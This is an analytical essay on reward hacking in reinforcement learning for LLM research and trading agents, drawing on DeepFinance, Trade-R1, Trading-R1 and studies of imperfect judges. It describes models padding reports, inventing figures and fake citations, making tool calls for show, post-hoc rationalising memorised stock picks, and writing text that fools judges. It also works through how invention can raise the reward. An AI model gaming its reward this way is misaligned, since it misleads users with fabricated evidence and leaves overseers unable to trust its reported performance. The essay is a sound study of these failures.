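Padding might still lose points on other criteria. A judge of analytical sufficiency may find a padded report shallow, and the presentation rules give the lowest mark to empty tables and pointless lists. AgentScope does not report that its agent padded anything, but the evidence formula does not guard against padding, and an agent that learned to pad would get a higher evidence score.

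### The price of an invented figure

Citation compliance is the only evidence check that has a nonzero weight in both sets of defaults. Half of its score is coverage, the share of key facts that have a citation, and the other half is authenticity, the share of those citations that are not fake. The judge counts a citation as fake if it clearly contradicts the evidence the agent retrieved.

A report with 20 key facts and 18 citations, 2 of them fake, scores 0.5 × 18/20 + 0.5 × 16/18 = 0.894. Suppose the agent then attaches a fake citation to one of the two uncited facts. The score rises slightly, to 0.5 × 19/20 + 0.5 × 16/19 = 0.896, even if the judge catches the new fake, and it rises to 0.922 if the judge misses it. A report in which every citation is fake still scores 0.5, provided that every key fact has one.

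The same arithmetic applies to invented data. Suppose a report has 20 key facts, all with genuine citations, and the agent adds one invented profit margin with a fake citation. If the judge catches the fake, the citation score drops from 1 to 0.976. That score has a weight of 0.25, so the total reward falls by 0.006. Analytical sufficiency has a weight of 0.5, so the invention still increases the total reward if it raises the analysis score by more than 0.012.

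Evidence traceability more than triples the penalty for the same invention, to about 0.02, using the weights given beside the formula and ignoring the three extra factors. The invention then raises the total reward only if it improves the analysis score by more than 0.04, which is still small compared with what a convincing figure might add to an argument. The earlier break-even calculations showed that large penalties fail when a judge rarely detects invention. Here the penalty is so small that even certain detection may not be enough to deter invention. The penalty becomes substantial only when an agent fabricates on a large scale. These calculations don't prove that the agent in the blog gained reward by inventing evidence, since its reward probably included a factuality term, whose weight the team has not published.

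### Tool calls and the plan

The tool-call penalty discourages the crudest shortcut, writing a report without any research. An agent that makes no tool calls loses 1.0, so even a perfect report earns a total reward of zero. An agent that makes one or two calls loses 0.5, and one that makes three or more loses nothing. AgentScope describes such penalties as a way to cut unproductive exploration early in training. They probably do this well, since a model that starts out answering from memory gets a clear signal to use its tools.

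They do not show that the agent used what it found. The released agent may make up to three calls in one turn, so it can escape the penalty by making three irrelevant searches in a single turn and then writing a report that ignores the results. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this kind of behaviour tool-call hacking, in which the agent makes valid calls but its reasoning does not depend on the results. Replacing the retrieved text would leave the answer unchanged. They blame training signals that reward calling a tool instead of using its results. When they trained a research agent on correct format and correct answers alone, its calls gradually narrowed to a few of the available tools. In DeepFinance, only the evidence and citation scores can catch calls made for show, because they check the report's claims against the tool output.

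The team also found that much early failure came from poor planning rather than cheating. Models could call tools but would start their analysis after finding one piece of data, which led to fragmented reports. The team therefore gave the agent a scaffold, a fixed sequence of stages. The agent first writes an outline with key questions for each section, without calling any tools. It then investigates section by section, summarises after each round of tool calls, and writes the report once it has enough data. If it finds a gap while writing, it can go back for one or two more rounds.

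For the solar request, the outline might have sections on factory capacity, demand, prices and company profits, each with a question that a filing or industry report could answer. The team expected the model to refine this routine into its own strategy during training. The scaffold is sensible, but it means some of the research process came from the instructions and not from the reward.

### Why failing tools encourage invention

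Financial data services limit how often a program can query them, time out, and sometimes return malformed data. In ordinary use a person can try again, but during training these failures change what the model learns. If a call for a manufacturer's margin times out, the agent has used part of its limited number of rounds and still has no figure. A report with an invented margin may then score better than one with a gap, and GRPO will reinforce the invention. The agent also learns to treat tool calls as wasted effort, because the call in that rollout returned nothing.

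The team put a cache between the agent and the services. The first time any rollout calls a tool with particular arguments, the system stores the result and returns it for every later identical call. This saves money, because rollouts for the same question often request the same data. It also makes scores easier to compare, because rollouts that make the same call receive the same answer. The team also downloaded many pages in advance from Tonghuashun, a Chinese financial data provider. The system retries failed tool calls and returns an error to the agent if the retries fail.

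Logging every tool call also lets a judge trace a claim in the report back to the original tool response, which is necessary for a grounding reward.

Some of the team's fixes create new problems. If a judge still fails after retries, the system records a score of zero so that the run can continue. The team accepts this as a minor inaccuracy, but the default group has only four rollouts. If four equally good reports would each have earned 0.7 and a judge failure reduces one score to zero, that report gets an advantage of −1.73, as though it were much worse than the others. Occasional random failures would add noise, but failures that occur more often on long or unusual reports would teach the agent to avoid writing them. The team has not published a failure rate.

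An agent trained in such a stable environment also gets little practice handling the service failures it will meet in real use. The account includes no test of whether the trained agent admits it could not obtain a figure or goes back to inventing one.

### What improved during training

The total reward rose from about 0.54 to 0.75. The team reports these changes in its parts:

| Score | Start of training | End of training |
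|---|---|---|
| Analytical sufficiency | about 0.30 | above 0.60 |
| Factuality | about 0.60 | about 0.73 |
| Citation traceability | 0.90–0.95 | 0.90–0.95 |
| Presentation | above 0.95 | above 0.95 |

Analytical sufficiency rose by 0.30 and has a weight of 0.5, so it accounts for 0.15 of the 0.21 gained overall. Most of the improvement therefore came from the score that the team had found easy to game, and in the released code the judge that assigns this score does not see the evidence. But if the agent had gone back to gaming it, factuality should have fallen as analytical sufficiency rose. Factuality rose too, and citation traceability held steady, which is the best evidence in the account that the redesign worked.

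The rise in the factuality and citation scores is limited evidence of better research, because the agent was also trained on those scores. The agent could have raised them by writing more safely, for example by adding easily verified claims. Scores from a reference judge would be more convincing. A factuality score of 0.73 also leaves considerable room for error in a field where, by the team's own standard, every key claim must have a verifiable source.

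The agent could learn almost nothing more from its presentation score. The judge gives 1, 3 or 5 points for each of eight features, including a summary at the top, clear headings and a separate section on risks. A score above 0.95 means that the average report lost less than one step, such as a drop from 5 to 3 on a single feature. At that level, presentation affects training only through rare lapses.

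The team's one published case study compares two reports on Chinese companies that expand abroad through their own brands, one written before training and one after. Before training, the agent chose Changying, Xingyu and Moutai, which the team considers weak matches for the question. After training, it chose Anker, Zeeho and Loctek, grouped companies by their route into foreign markets, and drew a general conclusion about manufacturers that move from making other firms' goods to selling under their own names. Citations rose from about 10 to about 21. Padding can raise a citation count, but choosing relevant companies is harder to fake because it requires understanding the question. A single example chosen by the developers can't show how often such improvements occurred.

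### The outside benchmark

The team also tested the agent on a benchmark that it had not designed. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, set 100 tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. A judge writes criteria for each task, then marks the agent's report and a reference report against them. The final score is

agent's mark / (agent's mark + reference's mark)

A report as good as the reference therefore scores 0.5, so a report that scores 0.476 is nearly as good. The last column below gives the agent's approximate mark as a percentage of the reference's, calculated from the overall score.

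| Model | Finance | Other fields | Overall | Share of reference's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct (base model) | 0.184 | 0.118 | 0.127 | 15% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.296 | 0.274 | 0.277 | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.417 | 0.423 | 0.422 | 73% |
| AgentScope's agent | 0.479 | 0.475 | 0.476 | 91% |

Although the agent had trained only on financial questions, it did almost as well outside finance as within it. The team concludes that the agent learned a research process that transfers to other subjects, but a habit of writing reports that judges like could also transfer.

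This result cannot show whether the agent stopped inventing data. The benchmark's software cleans up the formatting of a report's citations, and the judge then rates the report on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. A separate procedure visits each cited page and checks whether it supports the claim, but the team's table omits its results. Report quality and citation accuracy can differ widely. On a quality scale where 50 matches the reference, Du and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search 40.67 and Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro 40.22. Claude's citations were accurate 94% of the time, compared with 39% for the Perplexity model.

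The judge's marks are informative about ordinary reports. When DeepResearch Bench chose a new judge in May 2026, it tested candidates on 200 reports that people had already rated. GPT-5.5 scored 71.8 on the overall measure of agreement with human judgements, while the human raters scored 68.8 for agreement with one another. This supports using the judge to rank reports by quality as readers perceive it, though the raters used basic scoring criteria and did not audit each claim.

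The gain over the base model, from 0.127 to 0.476, may combine the effects of training with those of a better scaffold and tools. In TaoShuchang's breakdown, the base model scores only 0.148 for readability, equivalent to about 17% of the reference's mark, yet presentation was above 0.95 in the training curves from the start. Different judges and tasks could explain some of this gap, but the base model in the breakdown may also have run without the scaffold used in training, or failed to finish its reports. *WebWeaver* (2025) shows how much the surrounding system can matter. On another report benchmark, the same base model beat or tied with OpenAI's research agent in about 64% of comparisons when it ran in a system that keeps revising its outline as evidence arrives.

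The other baselines are also uncertain. *Report Synthesis on DeepResearch Bench (DRB)*, a page on the benchmark-results site Wizwand, lists Tongyi DeepResearch at 40.5, while the team's table lists it at 27.7. The two figures may come from different set-ups.

The comparison with Claude 3.7 is dated, since that model was already in the benchmark's first results in June 2025. Three days after the team's account came out, the top score on DeepResearch Bench was 57.00, and an open-source agent had 55.31. Beating Claude 3.7 shows that a fairly small open model can produce reports that score well, but 0.476 was not close to the best result at the time. The benchmark also changed its judge in May 2026, so the score is hard to compare with later ones, which appear on a separate leaderboard.

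### The missing comparison

Everything known about this case comes from its developers. *AgentJet* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the training framework, but the evaluations it outlines cover the party game Werewolves, academic translation, everyday app tasks and competition mathematics, not the finance agent. AgentScope calls its 30-question benchmark the project's "North Star metric", yet its results section gives only the training scores and the scores on the outside benchmark. Thirty questions would support only rough conclusions anyway. If an agent won half of 30 comparisons, the standard error would be about nine percentage points, before counting any errors by the judge.

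The account of the failures is still credible. Developers have little reason to make up embarrassing failures, and the theory predicts skipped tool calls and invented figures when a judge cannot see the evidence. The claim that the new reward fixed them is much weaker. Between the early experiments and the final agent, the team changed the reward, stabilised the tools and guided early training with a scaffold. Any of these changes could have led the agent to invent fewer figures.

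To isolate the effect of the reward, the team would have to train the same base model twice with the same questions, cached tools and scaffold, once with analytical sufficiency alone as the reward and once with the full reward. People who did not know which run a report came from could then check its figures against the logged tool responses. The log already exists for this purpose, and the default recipe needs only four rollouts per question, but the team has not published such a comparison.

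## Experiments that use stock-market returns as the reward

AgentScope's agent could raise its score by writing what its judges liked. Using stock returns as the reward seems to avoid this problem. If a model recommends a stock, the return over the next ten days does not depend on how many citations its report contains or how confident the report sounds, and the model cannot invent the return.

Stock returns are a noisy reward. Suppose careful analysis adds an average of half a percentage point to the ten-day return on the shares a model picks, while luck moves each pick by about five points in either direction. If one rollout analyses the evidence and another guesses, the careful one earns more only about 53% of the time, and training reinforces the guess the other 47%. Showing clearly that analysis helps would take roughly 800 independent comparisons, but a year of trading contains only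 about 25 separate ten-day periods. Rollouts are also rewarded for picking shares that rose for most of that year, whatever reasons they give, so the easiest thing for the model to learn is which shares went up.

By contrast, *FinSMART* (2026), which trains a model to judge the tone of financial news, argues that GRPO suits noisy market rewards because it only compares outputs within a group. This cancels out a rise in the whole market, but not the luck of individual shares. *AlphaPilot* (2026) addresses more of the noise by rewarding an agent according to how well a whole pool of trading signals correlates with later returns, so one lucky share matters less.

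### Training on returns alone

*Trade-R1*, published in January 2026, tested what Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, learns from market returns. For each trading day, the model read a briefing of about 30,000 tokens containing news, market data and comments from executives. It was also told to follow one of 15 investment styles, such as looking for reliable dividends. It then reasoned and chose shares. The model ran no searches, so the experiment only covers reasoning from evidence it was given.

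The reward was the portfolio's return over the next ten days, minus the return of the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, and minus 0.3% for trading costs. The researchers trained the model on Chinese shares from July 2024 to June 2025, using GRPO with eight rollouts per briefing. They then tested it on Chinese and US shares from July to October 2025 and averaged the results over five random seeds.

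The model trained on returns alone earned 37.62% in the Chinese test, compared with 32.60% for the untrained model. But its score for consistent reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.897 to 0.437, and its hallucination rate rose from 0.019 to 0.225. A developer who tracked only returns would have missed both changes. A judge assigned the consistency score, but the score wasn't part of this model's reward, so training against the judge can't explain the drop, which makes the drop the most convincing result in the paper.

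According to *Trade-R1*, the model memorised shares that had done well during training, picked them regardless of the briefing, and made up reasons afterwards. The US results fit this explanation. The memorised Chinese shares were no use there, and the model earned 12.63%, down from 16.90% before training. Hiding the company names in the Chinese briefings would have tested the explanation more directly, but the paper reports no such test.

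### Checking the reasoning

The proposed remedy is to make the reward depend on the reasoning as well as the return. The check has three steps:

1. Software finds the passages in the briefing that name each chosen share and keeps those closest in meaning to the model's output.
2. A judge, ByteDance's Doubao-seed-1.8, gives three scores from 0 to 1: whether the evidence supports the reasoning, whether the decision follows from the reasoning, and whether the evidence supports the decision.
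3. The average of the three is the consistency score, s.

One sample output in the paper shows why the check covers more than facts. The instruction was to look for distressed companies with new management and falling debt. The briefing identified none, and this point appears several times in the model's reasoning. The model still listed five companies to buy, mostly because their earnings had beaten forecasts. Those earnings figures came from the briefing, but they did not justify the decision under the instruction.

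Having the judge read only selected passages cut its reading from about 30,000 tokens to 10,000 and halved the evaluation time. It also made the reward more effective. The trained model's consistency was 0.974, compared with 0.807 when the judge read the whole briefing, and its return in the Chinese market was 37.76%, compared with 26.45%. But consistency is still an average of three scores, so high scores can offset a low one. A model that invents a fact, reasons logically from it, and happens to choose a share that the real evidence supports could score 0, 1 and 1, for a consistency of 0.67.

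### Combining consistency with the return

The simplest way to combine the return, r, with the reasoning score, s, is to multiply them. This works for profitable trades, where better reasoning gets a higher reward. But when a trade loses 4%, consistent reasoning (s = 1) gets −4 and incoherent reasoning (s = 0) gets 0, so the model can avoid the penalty by reasoning incoherently.

*Trade-R1* used stock-market returns as the reward and found that consistency averaged 0.711 on profitable trades and 0.578 on losing ones. The model could not predict exactly which trades would lose, but it may have identified the risky ones. Part of the gap might also arise because badly supported picks lose money more often.

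The researchers tried two other formulas. One adds a fixed bonus, giving r + 2s. The other is asymmetric:

- if the trade makes money, the reward is r × (0.5 + s)
- if it loses money or breaks even, the reward is r × (2 − s)

With returns in percentage points, the formulas give these rewards:

| Return | Consistency | Return alone | Multiplied | Fixed bonus | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
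| +4% | 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| +4% | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| −4% | 1 | −4 | −4 | −2 | −4 |
| −4% | 0 | −4 | 0 | −4 | −8 |

Under the asymmetric formula, consistent reasoning earns 4 points more than incoherent reasoning whether the trade wins or loses. The model trained with this formula kept a consistency of 0.966 even on losing trades.

Under this formula, a lucky trade can still earn a higher reward than a well-reasoned one. An incoherent trade that gains 4% receives a reward of 2, while a perfectly reasoned trade that gains 1% receives only 1.5. *Trade-R1* calls its method "gating", but a trade doesn't have to meet any condition before its profit counts. The paper also argues that the formula reduces noise, because halving the reward for lucky gains with incoherent reasoning cuts the variance by 75%. That calculation covers only profitable trades, and the formula doubles the penalty for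 incoherent losses, which quadruples the variance there.

It may even encourage gambling. Rearranging the formula gives

reward = 1.25r + |r| × (s − 0.75)

so a model with perfect consistency gets a bonus of a quarter of the price movement in either direction. Suppose it picks shares that are equally likely to gain or lose 4%. Its average reward is (6 − 4)/2 = 1, although it has no skill at all. With shares that move 8% either way, the average doubles to 2. Volatile shares with tidy justifications are therefore a good choice under this reward. In the Chinese test, the largest fall in the portfolio's value was 12.04% after asymmetric training, compared with 9.84% for the untrained model. That fits the calculation, but the fixed-bonus version, whose formula has no such preference, fell almost as far.

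### Whether the model got better at research

| Model | Return, China | Consistency, China | Return, US | Consistency, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.60% | 0.897 | 16.90% | 0.774 |
| Trained on return alone | 37.62% | 0.437 | 12.63% | 0.659 |
| Trained with fixed bonus | 39.38% | 0.956 | 11.40% | 0.758 |
| Trained with asymmetric reward | 37.76% | 0.974 | 15.34% | 0.777 |
| Market index | 17.91% | – | 10.43% | – |

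The asymmetric reward restored consistency in the Chinese test and cut the hallucination rate to 0.001. But *Trade-R1* names only the judge used in training, and the same judge may have produced these test scores. If so, the improvement could partly reflect the model learning to satisfy the judge, as could the rise in AgentScope's training scores. The judge also gave Claude 4 Sonnet, a much larger model, only 0.543 on the Chinese briefings, possibly because larger models draw on background knowledge missing from the briefing, which the check would count as unsupported. The researchers also stopped training at a preset step, and they leave open whether the model would have learned to exploit the judge with longer training.

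The US results are less encouraging, because every trained version earned less on average than the untrained model. The best version, trained with the asymmetric reward, had almost the same consistency as the untrained model and a slightly higher hallucination rate (0.080 against 0.069). Its average return was 1.6 points lower, but the standard deviations of the two results are 4.3 and 4.0 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. These figures provide no evidence that the model learned a way of analysing companies that carries over to another market.

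A similar check has worked better in mathematics. In *PRIME* (2026), rewarding only correct final answers also reinforced lucky guesses. Adding a check on the reasoning raised a small model's average accuracy from 37.12% to 41.70%. It is harder to raise accuracy on problems with known answers through plausible prose than to raise a judge's score that way, so the gain is good evidence that the check improved the model's ability.

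Four months of returns are a much weaker test. In China, the untrained Qwen3-8B earned 6 to 10 points more than Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, but in the US it earned less than all three. The small model is unlikely to be so much better at analyzing Chinese companies. Using five seeds does not solve this problem, because all five traded in the same months. The profits also came with considerable risk. The trained models had a Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above a safe rate by its volatility, of at most 3.07, compared with 3.31 for the Chinese index.

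*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) measured how much of such profits comes from skill. Wang tested six models in 91 simulated trading runs across three periods of the US market. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average. Wang then estimated how much each portfolio would have earned just from its exposure to the market and to general styles, such as holding fast-growing companies or recent winners. The remainder, called alpha, would include any gain from skill at choosing shares. Exposure accounted for 78% of the return in the median run, and no run had a statistically significant alpha.

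Wang tested existing models, not models trained on returns, so the results don't prove that such training fails. They do show why a developer needs to separate alpha from exposure, which *Trade-R1* did not do, before treating profit as evidence of skill.

### Trading-R1's failed first version

In *Trading-R1*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a still smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to write a long investment report that ends with one of five ratings, from strong sell to strong buy. An appendix describes a failed earlier version, Trading-R0. Few papers report abandoned reward schemes, according to *Agentic Trading*, a survey of 185 studies by Xia, You and colleagues (2026).

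Trading-R0's reward combined marks for format with marks for how well the rating matched later returns. One format rule gave 40% of its marks for sections of the right length, 25% for sections of similar length, 25% for having five to seven sections, and 10% for a short title. Six sections of 200 words under a short title would earn full marks under this rule, regardless of their content.

The model learned to exploit rules like this. Xiao and colleagues found sections full of boilerplate and padding, and some reports with perfect headings and bullet points but nonsensical or missing analysis. They also describe the model settling on "minimum viable outputs", the shortest text that would pass the checks. During training it swung between obeying the format rules and making noisy guesses about the market. They give no figures for how often any of this happened.

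The Trading-R1 team concluded that the format rules should be looser and that the model should learn one kind of goal at a time. They therefore trained it in three stages, first on structure, then on evidence, and then on the rating, with worked examples before each stage.

The evidence stage still rewarded form, however. A bullet point earned 0.40 for an opinion of 15 to 90 words with a citation, 0.35 for including text formatted as a quotation, and 0.25 for including text formatted as a source. The formula did not compare the quotation with the material the model was given. In a sample report on Microsoft, one bullet point announces a "golden cross", which occurs when a share's 50-day average price rises above its 200-day average and which many traders take as a sign of further gains. But the bullet point quotes a 50-day average of $388.54 and a 200-day average of $411.72, so no such crossing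 had happened. It still qualifies for full marks because it includes an opinion, a quotation and a source. The mistake may be an ordinary error, but this reward does not penalize it.

The rating reward had a similar weakness. Xiao and colleagues penalised the "HOLD hack", in which a model keeps answering "hold" to avoid being wrong about the direction of the price. Under the final table of rewards and the target mix of ratings, a model that always answers "hold" scores −0.33 on average, while one that always answers "buy" scores −0.06, the best average possible without reading the input. The researchers acknowledge that their training data, which mostly covered large companies in a rising market, biased the model towards buying.

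In a simulated test on five large US companies and an index fund, Trading-R1, which was trained with both examples and RL, averaged a 5.0% return over three months. GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2%, a version of Trading-R1 trained only on examples averaged 1.8%, and a version trained only by RL averaged 1.5%. These differences could easily be due to luck, because the test covered only six assets over three months. It also did not include Trading-R0.

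### Flaws in simulated trading histories

Real returns come from trading on an exchange, but a model in training usually trades in a backtest, a simulation that replays past prices. Xia and colleagues warn that policies can learn to exploit flaws in the simulation and then fail in a real market. One such flaw is leaving out trading costs. *Trade-R1* deducted 0.3% for costs, which would turn a 0.2% gain into a 0.1% loss. A simulation without costs would reinforce that trade, and the model could raise its reward by repeating it. The survey found explicit costs reported for only 47 of the 80 trading systems it examined most closely, and a time-ordered data split for 50.

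Timing errors can inflate the reward even more. Many backtests match news to prices by calendar date, so a headline published five minutes after the market closes appears alongside that day's closing price. Wang tested a rule that buys a share after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. The rule gained 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched by date, but lost 0.067% when the simulation released each headline at its true publication time and traded at the next opening price. A model trained in the first simulation would learn to follow headlines and earn a rising reward from trades that nobody could have made.

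If training uses months that the base model has already read about, the model can also earn the reward by remembering what happened instead of analyzing the data. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna no data and asked how individual shares had moved during 20-day periods in 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, while always giving the more common answer would have been right 53% of the time. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which trading agents' Sharpe ratios fell by 51 to 62% after their training data ended. *Trade-R1* used a test period after its base model's training data ended, which is one reason the test was so short.

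The Trading-R1 test is less secure, because the model could have learned from its training data which companies did well after the test period. Xiao and colleagues tested it on June to August 2024 and excluded those months from training, but the training data continued until May 2025. A more serious problem is that they say they label the correct ratings using future returns, but their printed procedure compares each price with earlier ones. If the training code did the same, the model could earn the rating reward by repeating the recent trend visible in its input.

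Automatic checks can catch some of these faults. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) uses programs to inspect the data and the backtest that an agent builds, and fails any run that uses information from after the decision date. Wang replays a model's recorded answers in copies of the market where every price and headline after a chosen day is random. If anything the model saw up to that day changes, future information has leaked. The check caught all 48 leaks that Wang planted when the chosen days were days on which the model made a decision. When it used fixed days, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data.

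## Experiments with judges that make mistakes

Markets provide answers to few research questions, so most developers still need a judge, and judges make mistakes. Random mistakes should mostly cancel out over thousands of rollouts. Mistakes caused by a particular writing style are more dangerous, because GRPO reinforces whatever scores above the group's average. Researchers have studied both kinds of mistake by training models with judges whose errors they could measure or had deliberately introduced.

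### A weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with judges of different quality. Two runs used 12,519 medical questions and two used 19,806 science questions. Each question had its own rubric. The model had no tools and wrote one answer of at most 2,000 tokens.

The two runs in each subject differed only in their judge. One used GPT-4o-mini as a cheap, weak judge, and the other used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A reference panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the answers with the same rubrics but was not used in training. Any gap between the training score and the panel's score therefore comes from the judges.

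The researchers first compared each judge with the panel's majority verdict on answers from the untrained model:

| Judge | Subject | Agrees with panel | Wrongly credits | Wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

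A judge can agree with the panel 83% of the time and still be wrong about many of the criteria it credits, because the untrained model's answers fail most criteria and a judge can often agree just by rejecting them. Suppose the panel credits 25 criteria out of 100, about the untrained model's level in medicine. At the error rates above, the weak judge rejects about 7 of those 25 and credits about 10 of the other 75. About 10 of its 28 credits, or more than a third, are therefore wrong before training begins.

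### The exploitation rate

A model can raise its reward by meeting more criteria or by getting more credit it doesn't deserve. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the model on a fixed set of 300 questions per subject every 25 training steps. At each test, they identified the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited at the previous test. The exploitation rate is the share of these newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject.

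Suppose the judge newly credits a solar report for comparing capacity with demand (weight 1.0), tracing the effect on profits (1.0), considering other causes (0.7) and including a summary table (0.3). If the whole panel rejects only the credit for tracing profits, the exploitation rate is 1.0 / 3.0 = 33%. The measure is conservative, because the rate would be zero if even one panel member accepted that credit.

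| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, the training reward kept rising in both subjects. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. Under the strong judge, the training score and the panel's score stayed close.

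The rise in the exploitation rate is more informative than its level, because a judge that is inconsistent on borderline criteria will newly credit some of them by chance, even if the model has learned nothing. *Rubric Dropout* points out that a fixed bias in either judge shifts its scores by a constant and so cannot make the two curves drift apart. The rate may also have risen partly because the model ran out of genuine improvements, leaving mostly undeserved credits among the new ones. Even so, by the end of the medical run, the panel unanimously rejected about two-thirds of the weak judge's new credits.

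Larger models did not reduce exploitation. The researchers repeated the medical run with the weak judge on 14B and 32B models. These reached higher panel scores than the 7B model, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The medical benchmark HealthBench gave an outside check on the medical runs. GPT-4.1 graded the answers to the same 1,000 conversations throughout:

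| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak judge, the model peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. (The paper's text gives a quarter, but its scores work out to a fifth.) It still finished well above its starting point, so by this measure the run would not count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which compares the trained model with the base policy. But a developer watching only the training reward would have kept training for 250 steps past the peak.

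### What the judges wrongly credited

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations for each case and wrote a sentence on why the training judge had been wrong. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into categories. The examples below apply the three main categories to a solar report.

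| Error | Share | Criterion | What the report contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | 36.0% | Gives figures for both factory capacity and demand | Figures for capacity only |
| Reading in what the report did not say | 34.6% | Explains why it relies on one capacity estimate over another | Two estimates, one of which it uses without giving a reason |
| Matching only the topic | 29.4% | Shows from company filings that margins fell in 2024 | A general passage about pressure on manufacturers' profits |

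Most of the partial credit went to answers that met one of two required conditions, which happened in 32.9% of all cases. The grading instructions required an answer to meet every part of a criterion to get credit, so a clear instruction was not enough to prevent this. A designer could split such a criterion in two, but a judge could still infer a missing explanation or accept a passage that is merely on the right subject.

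The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the errors reflect a general difficulty in checking rubrics. That is plausible, but the method may have made the mix look more uniform than it was, because one model described every failure under instructions to leave out all subject matter, and another sorted the descriptions into a fixed set of categories.

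An agent can benefit from any of these errors without inventing anything. It can get undeserved credit by mentioning many relevant subjects and leaving the judge to fill in the argument. Such a report would also look thorough to a hurried reader.

### How far a stronger judge helps

The strong judge clearly produced a better model, but the model's remaining exploitation rate is hard to interpret. The researchers compared the judges with medical and science experts on answers from older GPT-4 models. They used macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to a judge's performance on passes and on fails. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge, scored about 80 in both subjects, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. Since the strong judge agreed with experts about as well as the panel did, some of the credits that the panel rejected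 may have been deserved.

This comparison also leaves open whether the panel judges well after training has changed the answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in the Scale AI experiments, as the reference judge and trained smaller judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on its verdicts. They then used the smaller judges to train models on general requests. When the smaller judges gave a score without reasoning first, every model eventually scored lower with the reference judge while its training reward approached the maximum. A larger judge raised the peak score and delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

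Models trained with judges that reasoned before scoring kept earning higher scores from the reference judge, but Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the models had learned to write text that misled that judge as well. The sharpest increases came only after 700 to 1,000 training steps. The Scale AI runs lasted fewer than 500 steps, so they don't establish that GPT-OSS-120B would remain a safe training judge over a longer run.

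Using several reference judges reduces the risk that the result depends on one model's quirks. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which studies groups of judges as a training reward, warns that combining them reduces the biases peculiar to each judge but not those they share. The three members of the Scale AI panel come from different companies, but they could still all favour confident, well-organised prose. No judge can make up for what a rubric omits, either. When the same panel judged medical answers without the rubric, it usually preferred the untrained model's answers, even to those of the model trained with the strong judge.

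### Errors that cancel out and errors that grow

The Scale AI experiments compared judges that each had their own mixture of errors. Tasks with exact answers allow a cleaner test, because researchers can add one kind of error to an otherwise correct scoring system.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8B model to write short programs, which they could score by running tests. They then corrupted the scores at random. In the main experiment, with probability p, they reversed every test result for all the rollouts on a problem. A reversal changes the sign of each advantage A, so the average advantage becomes

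(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A

With p = 0.2, training still pushes in the right direction on average, at 60% of its normal strength. The model's late test score was within one percentage point of the clean run's 0.890 at error rates up to 20%, and about two points below it at 30%. There were few runs, however, and at 20% the data are also consistent with a loss of nearly three points. Reversing whole groups is also a mild form of noise, since it never changes how far apart the rewards within a group are. Corrupting 10% of individual rollouts did more damage than reversing 10% of whole groups.

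Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a judge that predicted which tests a program would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30B judge and 0.704 with a 4B judge, compared with 0.900 when real tests supplied the reward. These were single runs, and the two judges differed in how often they erred and in what they got wrong.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The judge was a program that had the correct answers, and they planted one error at a time in its judgments to isolate the effect of each. Models trained without these errors reached 85.6% accuracy, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of scoring errors.

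| Planted error | Result |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower learning, usually with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects every correct answer written in English | Slower learning |
| Credits any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls at 64.3% |
| Credits any answer containing "python" | Accuracy collapses to 0.6% |

A scoring system that at first rejected nearly every answer did less lasting harm than one that rewarded any answer containing a particular word. In the English experiment, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, because only correct answers could earn a reward. Under the other system, a model that reliably included the rewarded word earned full marks on every rollout, so the scores no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

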